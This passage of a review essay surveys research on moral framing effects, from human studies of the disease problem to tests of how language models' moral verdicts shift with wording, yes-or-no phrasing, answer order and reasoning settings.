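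Of 243 effect sizes, 116 come from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants, which change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe. The average effect was 0.55 for the original, 0.53 for the variants, and 0.46 for everything except the original, including the variants. The 36 results from unrelated cases therefore probably averaged only about 0.3, though this estimate ignores differences in sample size. Effects did not differ significantly between scenarios with lives at stake (0.51) and those without (0.43), but only 25 effect sizes came from the second group.

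McDonald and colleagues included the disease problem, unlike Demaree-Cotton. They excluded experiments that ask people for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgement, but counted a medical decision made for someone else as a moral judgement.

Publication bias probably inflates the average. The published record contained few small experiments with small effects, and many results clustered at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals preferred significant results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance. When they added 93 hypothetical missing results to restore the balance, the average fell to 0.22, a gap of about nine points. This correction assumes that the imbalance comes from unpublished work. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, such as a more striking vignette, then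 0.22 is too low. Either way, an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the famous difference between 72% and 22%.

### Giving one person both wordings

If the limits are calculated as in the car-sale example, the wording could have determined anywhere from 50% to 94% of the choices behind the 72% and 22%. By giving each participant both wordings, researchers can count the people who change their answers and see which way they change. With several kinds of frame, they can also check whether the same people are swayed by each. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used this design with their four kinds of frame, and they conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgements. That claim is more modest than Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument, which concerned moral intuitions in many circumstances.

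They also write that all earlier work on moral framing compared separate groups. But the meta-analysis, which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote and published the same year, includes 19 articles in which participants saw both frames. The average effect in those articles was 0.67, which can't be compared with the 0.50 from separate groups. The 0.50 figure divides the effect by the spread in people's answers, while the 0.67 figure divides it by the spread in how much individuals changed. If most people change by a similar amount, the second measure is large even when the change is small.

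Some people would change their answers even if they read the same text twice, so a count of changed answers does not isolate the effect of wording. That requires another group that reads one version both times. The share of that group who change their answers is the background rate, and only changes beyond that rate are evidence of framing.

### Stable intuitions that conflict

In the blog post *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) accepts that framing effects are real but denies that they show moral judgement to be generally unstable. He contrasts them with priming effects, in which something incidental, such as a dirty desk, was supposed to change people's moral judgements. Many priming findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, while the framing effect in the disease problem has replicated. Knobe rejects the view, which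 people once took both kinds of effect to support, that almost anything could change a judgement.

His alternative is that people have several intuitions that contradict each other. Looking at the disease problem, he reports three of his own:

- In the version about people saved, the certain option is correct.
- In the version about deaths, the gamble is correct.
- The correct answer cannot differ between the two versions.

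He has all three at once, and none goes away when he notices that they conflict. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is one. Philosophers are familiar with such conflicts. For example, many people think that a drunk driver who kills a child deserves more blame than one who hits a tree, but also that luck cannot affect blame.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument still holds on this reading, because it depends only on the verdicts contradicting each other, however steadily a person holds them. But the restrictionist remedy changes. In Bach's formulation, people should shield their intuitions from distorting influences, but on Knobe's account there is no undistorted condition to return to. A philosopher who finds both verdicts compelling needs an argument to decide which one to give up. She can also find such conflicts more easily than by running an experiment,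 by describing a case in both ways and checking whether her verdicts agree. This weakens the claim that nobody can tell in advance which intuitions are unreliable, although the check helps only if she thinks of the right second description.

Knobe's evidence for the conflict is mostly his own introspection. His account does fit Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that philosophers who claimed expertise on framing were no less swayed by loss wording than other philosophers. It fits order effects less well. The switch case has the same text whether it comes first or second, so two stable intuitions would not have different descriptions to respond to. A defender could say that reading the footbridge case first brings out a different intuition, but that is close to admitting that the verdict itself is unstable.

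### When a new wording changes the case

The restrictionist argument works only if the rewording is irrelevant. A workable test is whether a reader given one version could write the other without further information. The disease problem passes this test if its numbers are exact. Some critics reply that even logically equivalent wordings can convey different information, for instance because a speaker who talks of people "saved" seems to recommend the program. McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to show this case by case.

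Researchers who test language models often use "framing" for changes that do more than reword the same case. *A moral Turing test* applies the term to the contrast between diverting the trolley and pushing the man, which are different acts. The "ethical frames" in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a test of 14 models, instruct a model to be, for example, utilitarian or altruistic, so a changed verdict may only mean that the model followed the instruction. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates framing with a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of his patients survive. Choosing the second is therefore an error, but it does not show how a model treats two equivalent descriptions.

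The largest comparison of models and people on changes of this kind is by Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In November 2025 they tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and smaller Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on 302 dilemmas. Each dilemma offers one action that breaks a moral rule and one that keeps it. In one of them, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer altered the descriptions in three ways and left the two actions the same:

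- They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- They described the suffering vividly, adding the hostages' terrified screams on a recording.
- They made the people in danger close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

Each model answered every version of every dilemma 60 times, across three forms of the question and both orders of the answers, with written-out reasoning switched off. Most of the average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. A survey of 132 people covered 20 of the dilemmas and showed each person only one version of each.

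| Change to the description | People | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Victims made family or friends | 12.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

The figures are average percentage-point increases in choosing the rule-breaking action. The model figures come from the 108 dilemmas with all three changes.

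None of these changes is clearly irrelevant, and Sauter and Schirmer call them morally relevant. The first adds a fact to the hostage case, because the original text does not mention further crimes. A judge who gave that fact no weight would be ignoring a reason for acting. Whether the third is relevant depends on moral theory. A strict impartialist thinks it does not matter whose family the hostages are, so she would call a 12-point shift an error. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and would find it odd if the change had no effect.

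The vivid description comes closest to a pure change of wording. Readers can assume that kidnapped hostages are frightened, so the screams add little information, though they might indicate worse suffering than a reader would have supposed. Sauter and Schirmer had no control condition with an irrelevant addition of similar length, so it is unclear how much of any shift came from the content of the new text and how much from simply adding text.

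The people in the survey seem to have responded most to family ties, and the models to stated benefits. The evidence for the human finding is weak, because the confidence intervals for the three human shifts overlap almost completely (the narrowest runs from 4 to 13 points and the widest from 4 to 18). The sample was also 86% European and mostly under 35, and participants were told to go with their gut feeling.

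Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether models shift on the same dilemmas as people do. They report 18 correlations for the six models, one from each provider, that agreed best with people on the unaltered dilemmas. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 do. But only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift on any single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Noise on this scale would hide a good deal of real agreement. The survey is therefore poor evidence about how closely any model follows people from case to case, though it is good evidence that people respond to all three changes.

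*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did include a control, comparing deliberate reframings with plain paraphrases in three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). On moral dilemmas, a rewording that highlighted the values on one side reversed 33% to 43% of decisions, compared with 12% to 14% for a paraphrase. However, one of the reframings changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the main reason for removing the post, that its ideology is harmful. The reframings also always favoured the option the model had not chosen, whereas a paraphrase favours neither option, so the comparison overstates how much ordinary variation in wording would matter.

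The other two reframings, which contrasted short-term with long-term consequences or described an option more vividly, stayed closer to the original meaning. On moral dilemmas, they generally reversed about as many decisions as a paraphrase did. The exception was Qwen, where the time frame reversed 26% of decisions and a paraphrase reversed 13%. The vivid versions did produce more reversals with a large change in the model's probabilities. For these models, most of the extra reversals on moral dilemmas came from the kind of rewording most likely to change the content.

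The same doubt applies to a medical test from August 2026. *Same Facts, Different Updates* gave models new information about two patients competing for treatment, in either neutral or moralised wording. GPT-5-mini reversed its choice almost every time when the wording was moralised. Moralised wording made GPT-5.2 reverse its choice about twice as often when the information concerned a patient's wealth, but had little effect when it concerned whether the patient was a caregiver. Moralised wording may state a reason that neutral wording leaves the reader to supply, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily making a mistake.

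### Lives saved and lives lost in model tests

The disease problem avoids most of these difficulties. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested a version of it on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all answering without written-out reasoning (*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, 2026). Each of four scenarios offered a choice between keeping a third of what was at risk for certain and taking a gamble that would keep all or nothing. One scenario was an outbreak threatening 600 people, and the others concerned a reserve fund, municipal equipment and a wildfire.

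Every model chose the certain option less often when the wording was about losses. Averaged over the four scenarios, the drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which fell from 84% to 5%. People usually shift in the same direction. Llama's answers under each wording were also fairly repeatable, so its inconsistency came more from the change in wording than from random variation, which is the pattern Knobe describes in people.

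These effect sizes depend on the exact wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap changed by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single vignette in a single wording therefore gives a poor estimate of how much framing affects a model's answers.

They also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. The gaps mostly shrank, but most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so the models may have had new reasons for caution without becoming less sensitive to wording. The wording effect was most persistent in the outbreak scenario. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in 73% of runs when the text said that 400 people would die, and GPT-4o did in 66%. In every other case, including the same outbreak worded as people saved, both chose it at least 96% of the time.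 Without the outbreak, their gaps were no more than 3 points.

For these two models, the remaining effect was almost entirely in the one scenario about human lives. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest two explanations but tested neither. The models may have learnt the typical response to a textbook problem, or they may respond to the explicit mention of deaths. Testing them on a new scenario with lives at stake and a different structure would help to distinguish these explanations. The data from the 198 students in the same study cannot do this, because the students saw the outbreak only in the version about people saved. Their choices differed by 19 points between gain and loss scenarios when they had opened at most one card, but the two sets of scenarios also differed in topic and in position in the survey.

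The effect appears in a milder form when models give advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes requests for advice that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the wording changed the category of the recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. A model that becomes hesitant would probably mislead a user less than one that recommends the opposite.

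Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, found that some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when asked whether the agent should *not* act. This looks more like a failure to process the question than a moral judgement. Changing who narrates a story is harder to classify, since a narrator may reveal what she knew or intended.

It is not yet clear whether models that reason before answering avoid the saved-and-lost effect in moral cases. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on gambles for money. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to gains and losses, more so than the people, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this result as their reason for not testing reasoning models. But Ge and colleagues score a model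 as consistent if it prefers a gamble for gains and rejects the corresponding gamble for losses. This scoring makes sense only if money to be won has become money to be lost, which changes the facts.

The reasoning models in that experiment behaved much like someone who maximises the expected payoff, and Ge and colleagues link this to training in mathematics. That rule settles most gambles for money, but not the disease problem, because the certain option and the gamble both save 200 people on average. A reasoning model might identify the two wordings as equivalent and give the same answer to both. Or it might calculate that the options are tied and then choose between them on some other basis, possibly including the wording.

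## Asking whether a model approves or opposes

The "save" and "kill" wordings describe the same act differently. A researcher can also keep the description the same and reverse the question, asking whether someone opposes an action instead of whether they approve of it. A person with a settled view answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Many language models often give the same answer to both, so the view a researcher attributes to them depends on which question she asks.

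### People and models on the same dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the US and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. They prompted the models either to advise the person in the dilemma or to imitate a participant. All four models came out before 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

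In 13 of the dilemmas, cost-benefit reasoning favoured one option and a moral rule favoured the other. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, gives the example of whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Psychologists call this preference for inaction "omission bias", the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act.

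The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

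The second study, with 474 new participants, added reversed questions. For example, if someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help, a model biased towards "no" might answer "no" both to "Should I leave the call?" and to "Should I stay on the call?" Cheung and colleagues found this bias in most of the models but not in people. An earlier draft, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

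A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average gap between the two forms of the question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The larger gaps are a reason to doubt the models both as advisers and as imitations of people.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

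Omission bias and a preference for the word "no" are easy to confuse because "no" is often the answer that leaves things as they are. A case from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) helps separate them. In it, a friend of the agent can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first two questions below follow the paper's, and the last two reverse them.

| If the agent does nothing | Question | Meaning of "no" |
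|---|---|---|
| The deer lives on in pain | Will you tell your friend to go ahead? | Doing nothing |
| The friend kills the deer | Will you stop your friend? | Doing nothing |
| The deer lives on in pain | Will you keep quiet? | Acting |
| The friend kills the deer | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Acting |

A model that always prefers inaction and a model that always prefers the word "no" both answer "no" to the first two questions, so the last two are needed to distinguish them. On those, the model that prefers inaction answers "yes", while the other still answers "no".

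Lee and colleagues wrote 218 scenarios, each with a pair of questions like the first two, and counted answering "no" to both as omission bias. The rate was 55% for Gemma-3-12B, 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Gemma-3-27B and 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Some or all of the measured bias could be a preference for answering "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash was more often inconsistent in the opposite direction, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of scenarios.

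These rates are also higher than they would be for a typical dilemma. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios that divided a panel of personas, each created by prompting a model to follow a different moral theory. Across the eight models they tested, the rate averaged about 30% on the scenarios they kept and 12% on a sample of those they rejected.

Researchers can solve the first problem by asking each question in both its original and reversed forms and averaging the results. A uniform preference for "no" then cancels out, so any remaining preference for inaction needs another explanation. Cheung and colleagues found omission bias again in their second study, which included reversed questions.

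The two biases also differ as evidence about a judge's reliability. Reversing the question doesn't change the case, so someone who answers "no" to both forms has contradicted herself. Changing the default outcome, however, changes what the agent has to do. Someone who thinks people are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow could decline both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. Whether that is an error depends on moral theory, much as it does when a change to a dilemma puts the judge's own family in danger.

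### The effect of chatbot training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was trained further as a chatbot, and the third was Centaur, the model tuned on psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

Centaur also had extra training but did not show the biases, so extra training alone is not enough to produce them. The version that had only learnt to predict text is weaker evidence, because a model that answered almost at random would also show neither bias.

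Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training likely causes both biases. Maier's explanation is that developers train a chatbot towards what they and its users consider good behaviour, and that people's ratings of single replies are not enough to detect inconsistency between replies. This is plausible, since someone who rates one cautious answer never sees the answer to the reversed question. But the experiment covers only one family of models, and it does not show which part of chatbot training is responsible, such as learning to follow instructions or learning to refuse harmful requests.

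### What a yes-or-no answer combines

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, set out to explain the yes-no gap. Between June and August 2026, Huang tested ten models:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5
- GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna
- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

Most of the models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The experiment used 1.35 million requests, each in a new conversation. The 20 dilemmas came from Cheung and colleagues' materials, 19 of them word for word. The main results leave out the two veterinary cases, which some models refused to answer, and use the other 18.

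Suppose a prompt asks "Do you approve?" and tells the model to answer yes or no. The model might answer "no" too often because it tends to deny whatever a question asks, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours the option printed last. Changing "approve" to "oppose" can reveal a bias towards "no" but cannot show which of the three causes it, because "no" still denies what the question asks, is still the same word and is still printed last.

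Huang used four kinds of question to separate them:

1. **Ratings.** The model rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, on scales such as 0 to 10. The average difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, measures the model's position without any "yes" or "no".
2. **Reversed questions.** The model answered yes-or-no questions in pairs such as "approve" and "oppose", with the answers printed as "yes or no" and as "no or yes".
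3. **Codes.** The model answered the same pairs with a letter, where A sometimes meant yes and sometimes no, again in both printed orders. Other versions used numbers, signs or words as the code.
4. **Free text.** The model said in its own words what it would do.

The analysis of the reversed questions starts from two proportions. Let *p*₊ be how often the model sides with the option that cost-benefit reasoning favours when "yes" expresses that choice, and *p*₋ how often it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

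*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The first quantity, *z*, estimates the model's stance, which is its position after answer-form effects are balanced out. These effects are changes in the recorded verdict caused by the answer words, the labels or the option order. A stance of 1 means the model's verdicts always favour the cost-benefit option, and −1 means they never do. The second quantity, *b*, is the pull towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). A consistent judge has the same *p*₊ and *p*₋, so the pull is zero.

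For example, suppose a model answers "yes" in 30% of runs when asked whether it approves of an action, so *p*₊ = 0.30. When asked whether it opposes the action, it answers "no" in 80% of runs, so *p*₋ = 0.80. Its stance is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10, slightly in favour, and its pull is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, strongly towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model accepts the action 30% of the time, while one who asked only the second would report 80%.

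### Separating the word from its position

Comparing the two printed orders separates the pull towards "no" into an effect of the word and an effect of position. If a model favours the word "no", it does so in either order. If it favours the last option, the pull is stronger when "no" comes last and weaker when "no" comes first. The average of the two pulls is therefore the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position.

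Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull, at −0.91 with the usual "yes or no". Huang splits this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position. With "no or yes", the position effect reverses, so the pull should be about −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. Averaging the two orders would remove the effect of position but leave the −0.70 due to the word.

For Sonnet 4.5, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the model often failed to give a usable yes or no. The estimates use only the 43% of question sets in which it answered all four versions.

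The table shows the eight models that Huang tested without reasoning. The last column comes from the letter questions, where a positive figure means the model tended to affirm whatever it was asked.

| Model | Pull with "yes or no" | From the word | From position | Pull towards affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
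| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Answering "no" to both questions is not always inconsistent, because someone may neither approve of an action nor oppose it. But a neutral judge should give the same answers when letters or numbers stand for "yes" and "no", and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its pull of −0.70 with words became +0.04 with letters, though on only 11 dilemmas, and −0.13 with numbers. This suggests that the model was responding mainly to the word "no" and not to its meaning.

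### A pull towards affirming

GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on the plain yes-or-no questions, with a pull of −0.08. On the letter questions, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming what the question asked, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Together with its stance on those questions, this pull meant that it affirmed approving of the cost-benefit option in about 57% of runs and opposing the same option in about 85%, a pattern that neutrality cannot explain. The pull was positive for all five kinds of code and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

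Huang concludes that the plain test hides this pull. This requires something in the plain question to cancel it, such as an equally strong pull towards the word "no". The results with other codes show little sign of one, because Luna favoured "I do" over "I do not". Part of the pull may come from having to translate an answer into a code, and that part would be absent from the plain question.

The size of the pull also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang's main experiment changes a single verb, while Cheung and colleagues replace the whole question with one about the opposite action. Huang also tried their method on three models without reasoning. Luna's pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.13, not distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared instead. Haiku 4.5's overall pull strengthened from −0.74 to −0.94, and Sonnet 4.5's from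 −0.91 to −0.96.

All three models therefore answered "no" more often under the method that Cheung and colleagues used. Neither method reverses the question perfectly, because "oppose" is not the exact opposite of "approve", and a question about the opposite action may raise different considerations. Researchers who report a figure for a model's yes-no bias need to state which reversal they used.

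### Robustness and decided cases

A small average pull can mean that the form of the question has little influence on a model, or that the model strongly favoured one answer to most of the dilemmas. If a model strongly favours the judgement that an action is wrong, a slight pull towards "yes" will not change its answer.

To distinguish these, Huang fitted a curve to each model's answers across the dilemmas. Let θ be the model's position on a dilemma according to its ratings. The fitted proportions are

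*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + *m*)/*s*))

*p*₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *m*)/*s*))

The parameter *m* measures susceptibility, meaning how far the form of the question shifts the model along its own rating scale. The parameter *s* measures how sharply the model's answers change as θ moves away from zero, and a smaller *s* means a more decisive model.

For a model with *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2, the formulas give *p*₊ = 0.27 and *p*₋ = 0.73 on a dilemma where it is evenly balanced (θ = 0), a pull of −0.46. On a dilemma where it strongly favours the cost-benefit option (θ = 0.8), they give 0.95 and 0.99, a pull of only −0.04. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but a researcher who tested only clear cases would conclude that the model was consistent.

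Three configurations with small average pulls turned out to be quite different:

- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly balanced on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any susceptibility should have been easy to see, and still showed almost none (*m* = −0.03).
- Gemini 3 Flash was close to balanced on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option were offsetting each other.
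- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that the data say little about its susceptibility.

Huang calls only the first of these robust. The 95% interval for its *m* runs from −0.12 to 0.09, so a moderate susceptibility is still possible. The description also covers only the answer word and its position. The same configuration's pull towards affirming was +0.22 with letters and +0.31 with plus and minus signs.

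Huang tested the fit by predicting how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes-or-no answers. The predicted average pull of the word was −0.44, and the result was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have predicted the effect of position better. The fit helps explain why a pull differs between easy and hard cases, but it can't yet predict which verdicts will flip.

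### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the pull in the models where it was largest. The pull went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5, and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

The other models followed no common pattern. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the effect of position but barely changed the effect of the word. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no pull without reasoning, but a pull of +0.19 towards "yes" with a little reasoning and +0.11 with a lot. Luna's pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, an improvement that was not visible in its overall pull, which hardly changed.

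The reasoning setting a researcher requests is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. On the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests, and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. Comparing "no reasoning" with "low reasoning" in these models therefore mostly means comparing two sets of responses produced without reasoning.

In the GPT models, reasoning changed the judgement itself as well as how it was expressed. When reasoning was raised from none to high, the average rating on the scale from −1 to 1 moved towards the cost-benefit option by 0.10 in GPT-5.5 and by 0.19 in both GPT-5.4-mini and Luna. None of the Claude models showed a detectable shift. A verdict that changes after reasoning may therefore reflect a different judgement rather than a more accurate report of the same one.

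Results also depend on when a model is tested. Huang repeated some questions to Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks in the summer of 2026, under an unchanged model name and without reasoning. The model's measured sensitivity to option order roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its yes-no pull stayed at −0.27. Huang could not tell what had changed on the provider's side.

### Answers in the model's own words

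If the answer words cause much of the problem, a researcher can stop asking for them. In the free-text version, the model was told to state the single course of action it would take without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, from different families, then separately recorded which option, if either, each reply chose.

Models rarely avoided making a choice. Both judges recorded one in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply made a choice, not which choice it made. Reversing the order in which a judge saw the options never changed the recorded choice in 2,257 comparisons. Huang also checked 120 difficult replies by hand, without seeing the judges' decisions, and likewise found that the direction of a choice was almost always clear, but sometimes it was debatable whether there was one.

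The free-text stance closely followed the ratings across dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87 for the configurations tested. It matched the balanced stance from the yes-or-no questions equally well. This is good evidence that most of these models have a stance that several methods can recover, even when the answer to a single yes-or-no question is misleading.

Gemini 3 Flash shows why the distinction is useful. It favoured the cost-benefit option in several dilemmas about sacrificing someone, where the other models rejected it. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, it rated that option +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. It gave reasons for the sacrifice before rating it and chose the same option in free text, so the difference was real and not an effect of the answer format.

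A correlation would stay high even if free text shifted every answer towards the same option, because it compares only the ranking and spacing of dilemmas. Free-text results are also missing for two of the 23 configurations, both of them Haiku 4.5, which had the second-largest pull. The free-text prompts never named a particular action, so the results don't show whether a user who asks "Should I quit?" gets different advice from one who asks "Should I stay?" when the model can reply at length, which is how most people use a chatbot.

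### Whether models amplify a human bias

Cheung and colleagues' title describes the models' biases as amplified. That description fits the omission bias in the 13 moral dilemmas, where people also preferred inaction, but less strongly than the models did. It fits the other results less well. In the collective action problems, people chose the altruistic option about equally often whether or not it required action, so there was little human bias to amplify. Dolan also reports that people showed no omission bias in the Reddit dilemmas.

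Huang's experiment did not test omission bias, so it does not overturn the omission result, but its ratings allow a rough check on newer models. In five of the dilemmas, the cost-benefit option means acting in one version and doing nothing in another. A model with omission bias should rate that option more favourably when it means doing nothing. On a simple average of Huang's figures over the 23 configurations, the rating rises by 0.21 for assisted suicide, with a rise in every configuration, and by 0.06 or less for three other dilemmas.

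The fifth dilemma, about an endowment, shows a much larger rise, of 0.58. However, Huang also rewrote its omission version so that the main character has to sign a resolution, and the rating was still 0.45 higher than in the original action version. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from something in the texts other than whether the character acts. Five dilemmas are too few to be conclusive, and ratings may show a different pattern from choices, but the results suggest that a strong preference for inaction is not a general feature of mid-2026 models.

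Cheung and colleagues present the yes-no gap as a bias that people do not share, so it is not an amplified human bias. It also varies among chatbots. With the usual "yes or no", 12 of Huang's 23 configurations had a detectable bias towards "no", three had one towards "yes", and eight had no detectable bias either way. Every bias towards "no" larger than 0.1 came from a Claude model. All ten models are chatbots, so chatbot training does not always produce a preference for "no", even if it did in Llama 3.1.

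Huang's experiment was not designed to compare models with people and had no human participants. It uses the human choice rates from Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas only as background. People might also answer "no" to both the approve and the oppose question, especially if they are undecided. The 4.6-point human gap comes from different questions about different dilemmas, so it can't serve as the human baseline for a pull of −0.91. A fair comparison would ask people the same reversed questions in both printed orders, with each person seeing only one version of each dilemma.

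## Trolley and Moral Machine results that changed when the question was reformatted

Two published claims about language models' moral views each relied on a single question format. One was that a reasoning model is more willing than an ordinary chatbot to sacrifice one person to save five. The other was that models broadly share people's priorities about whom a self-driving car should spare. Neither claim fully held when other researchers changed the format.

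### Whether reasoning makes a model more utilitarian

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the switch and footbridge cases to two OpenAI models from 2024: o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, which does not. The prompt for the switch case read "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", with instructions to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. Across 1,000 requests, o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. In the footbridge case, o1-mini endorsed pushing the man in 40.1% of replies, and GPT-4o never did.

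Pfeffer and colleagues interpreted this as a shift towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They wondered whether models that are better at logic are also more receptive to utilitarian reasoning. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompt. Two of them had reason to think the wording mattered, because they had co-written *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). It reported that in December 2022, when ChatGPT was given differently worded versions of the same question about sacrificing one person to save five, it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

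*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer directly, and o3 and o3-mini, which reason first. Each model received each original prompt 1,000 times on 5 March 2026. In the switch case, the share of yes replies was 100% for o3-mini, 87% for o3 and 30% for GPT-4o. This resembled the original result, except that GPT-4o-mini also replied yes 99% of the time, although it does not reason first.

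Nine days later, Himmelreich sent four versions of each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

| Case and model | Original prompt | Answers printed "No or Yes" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch: o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
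| Switch: o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

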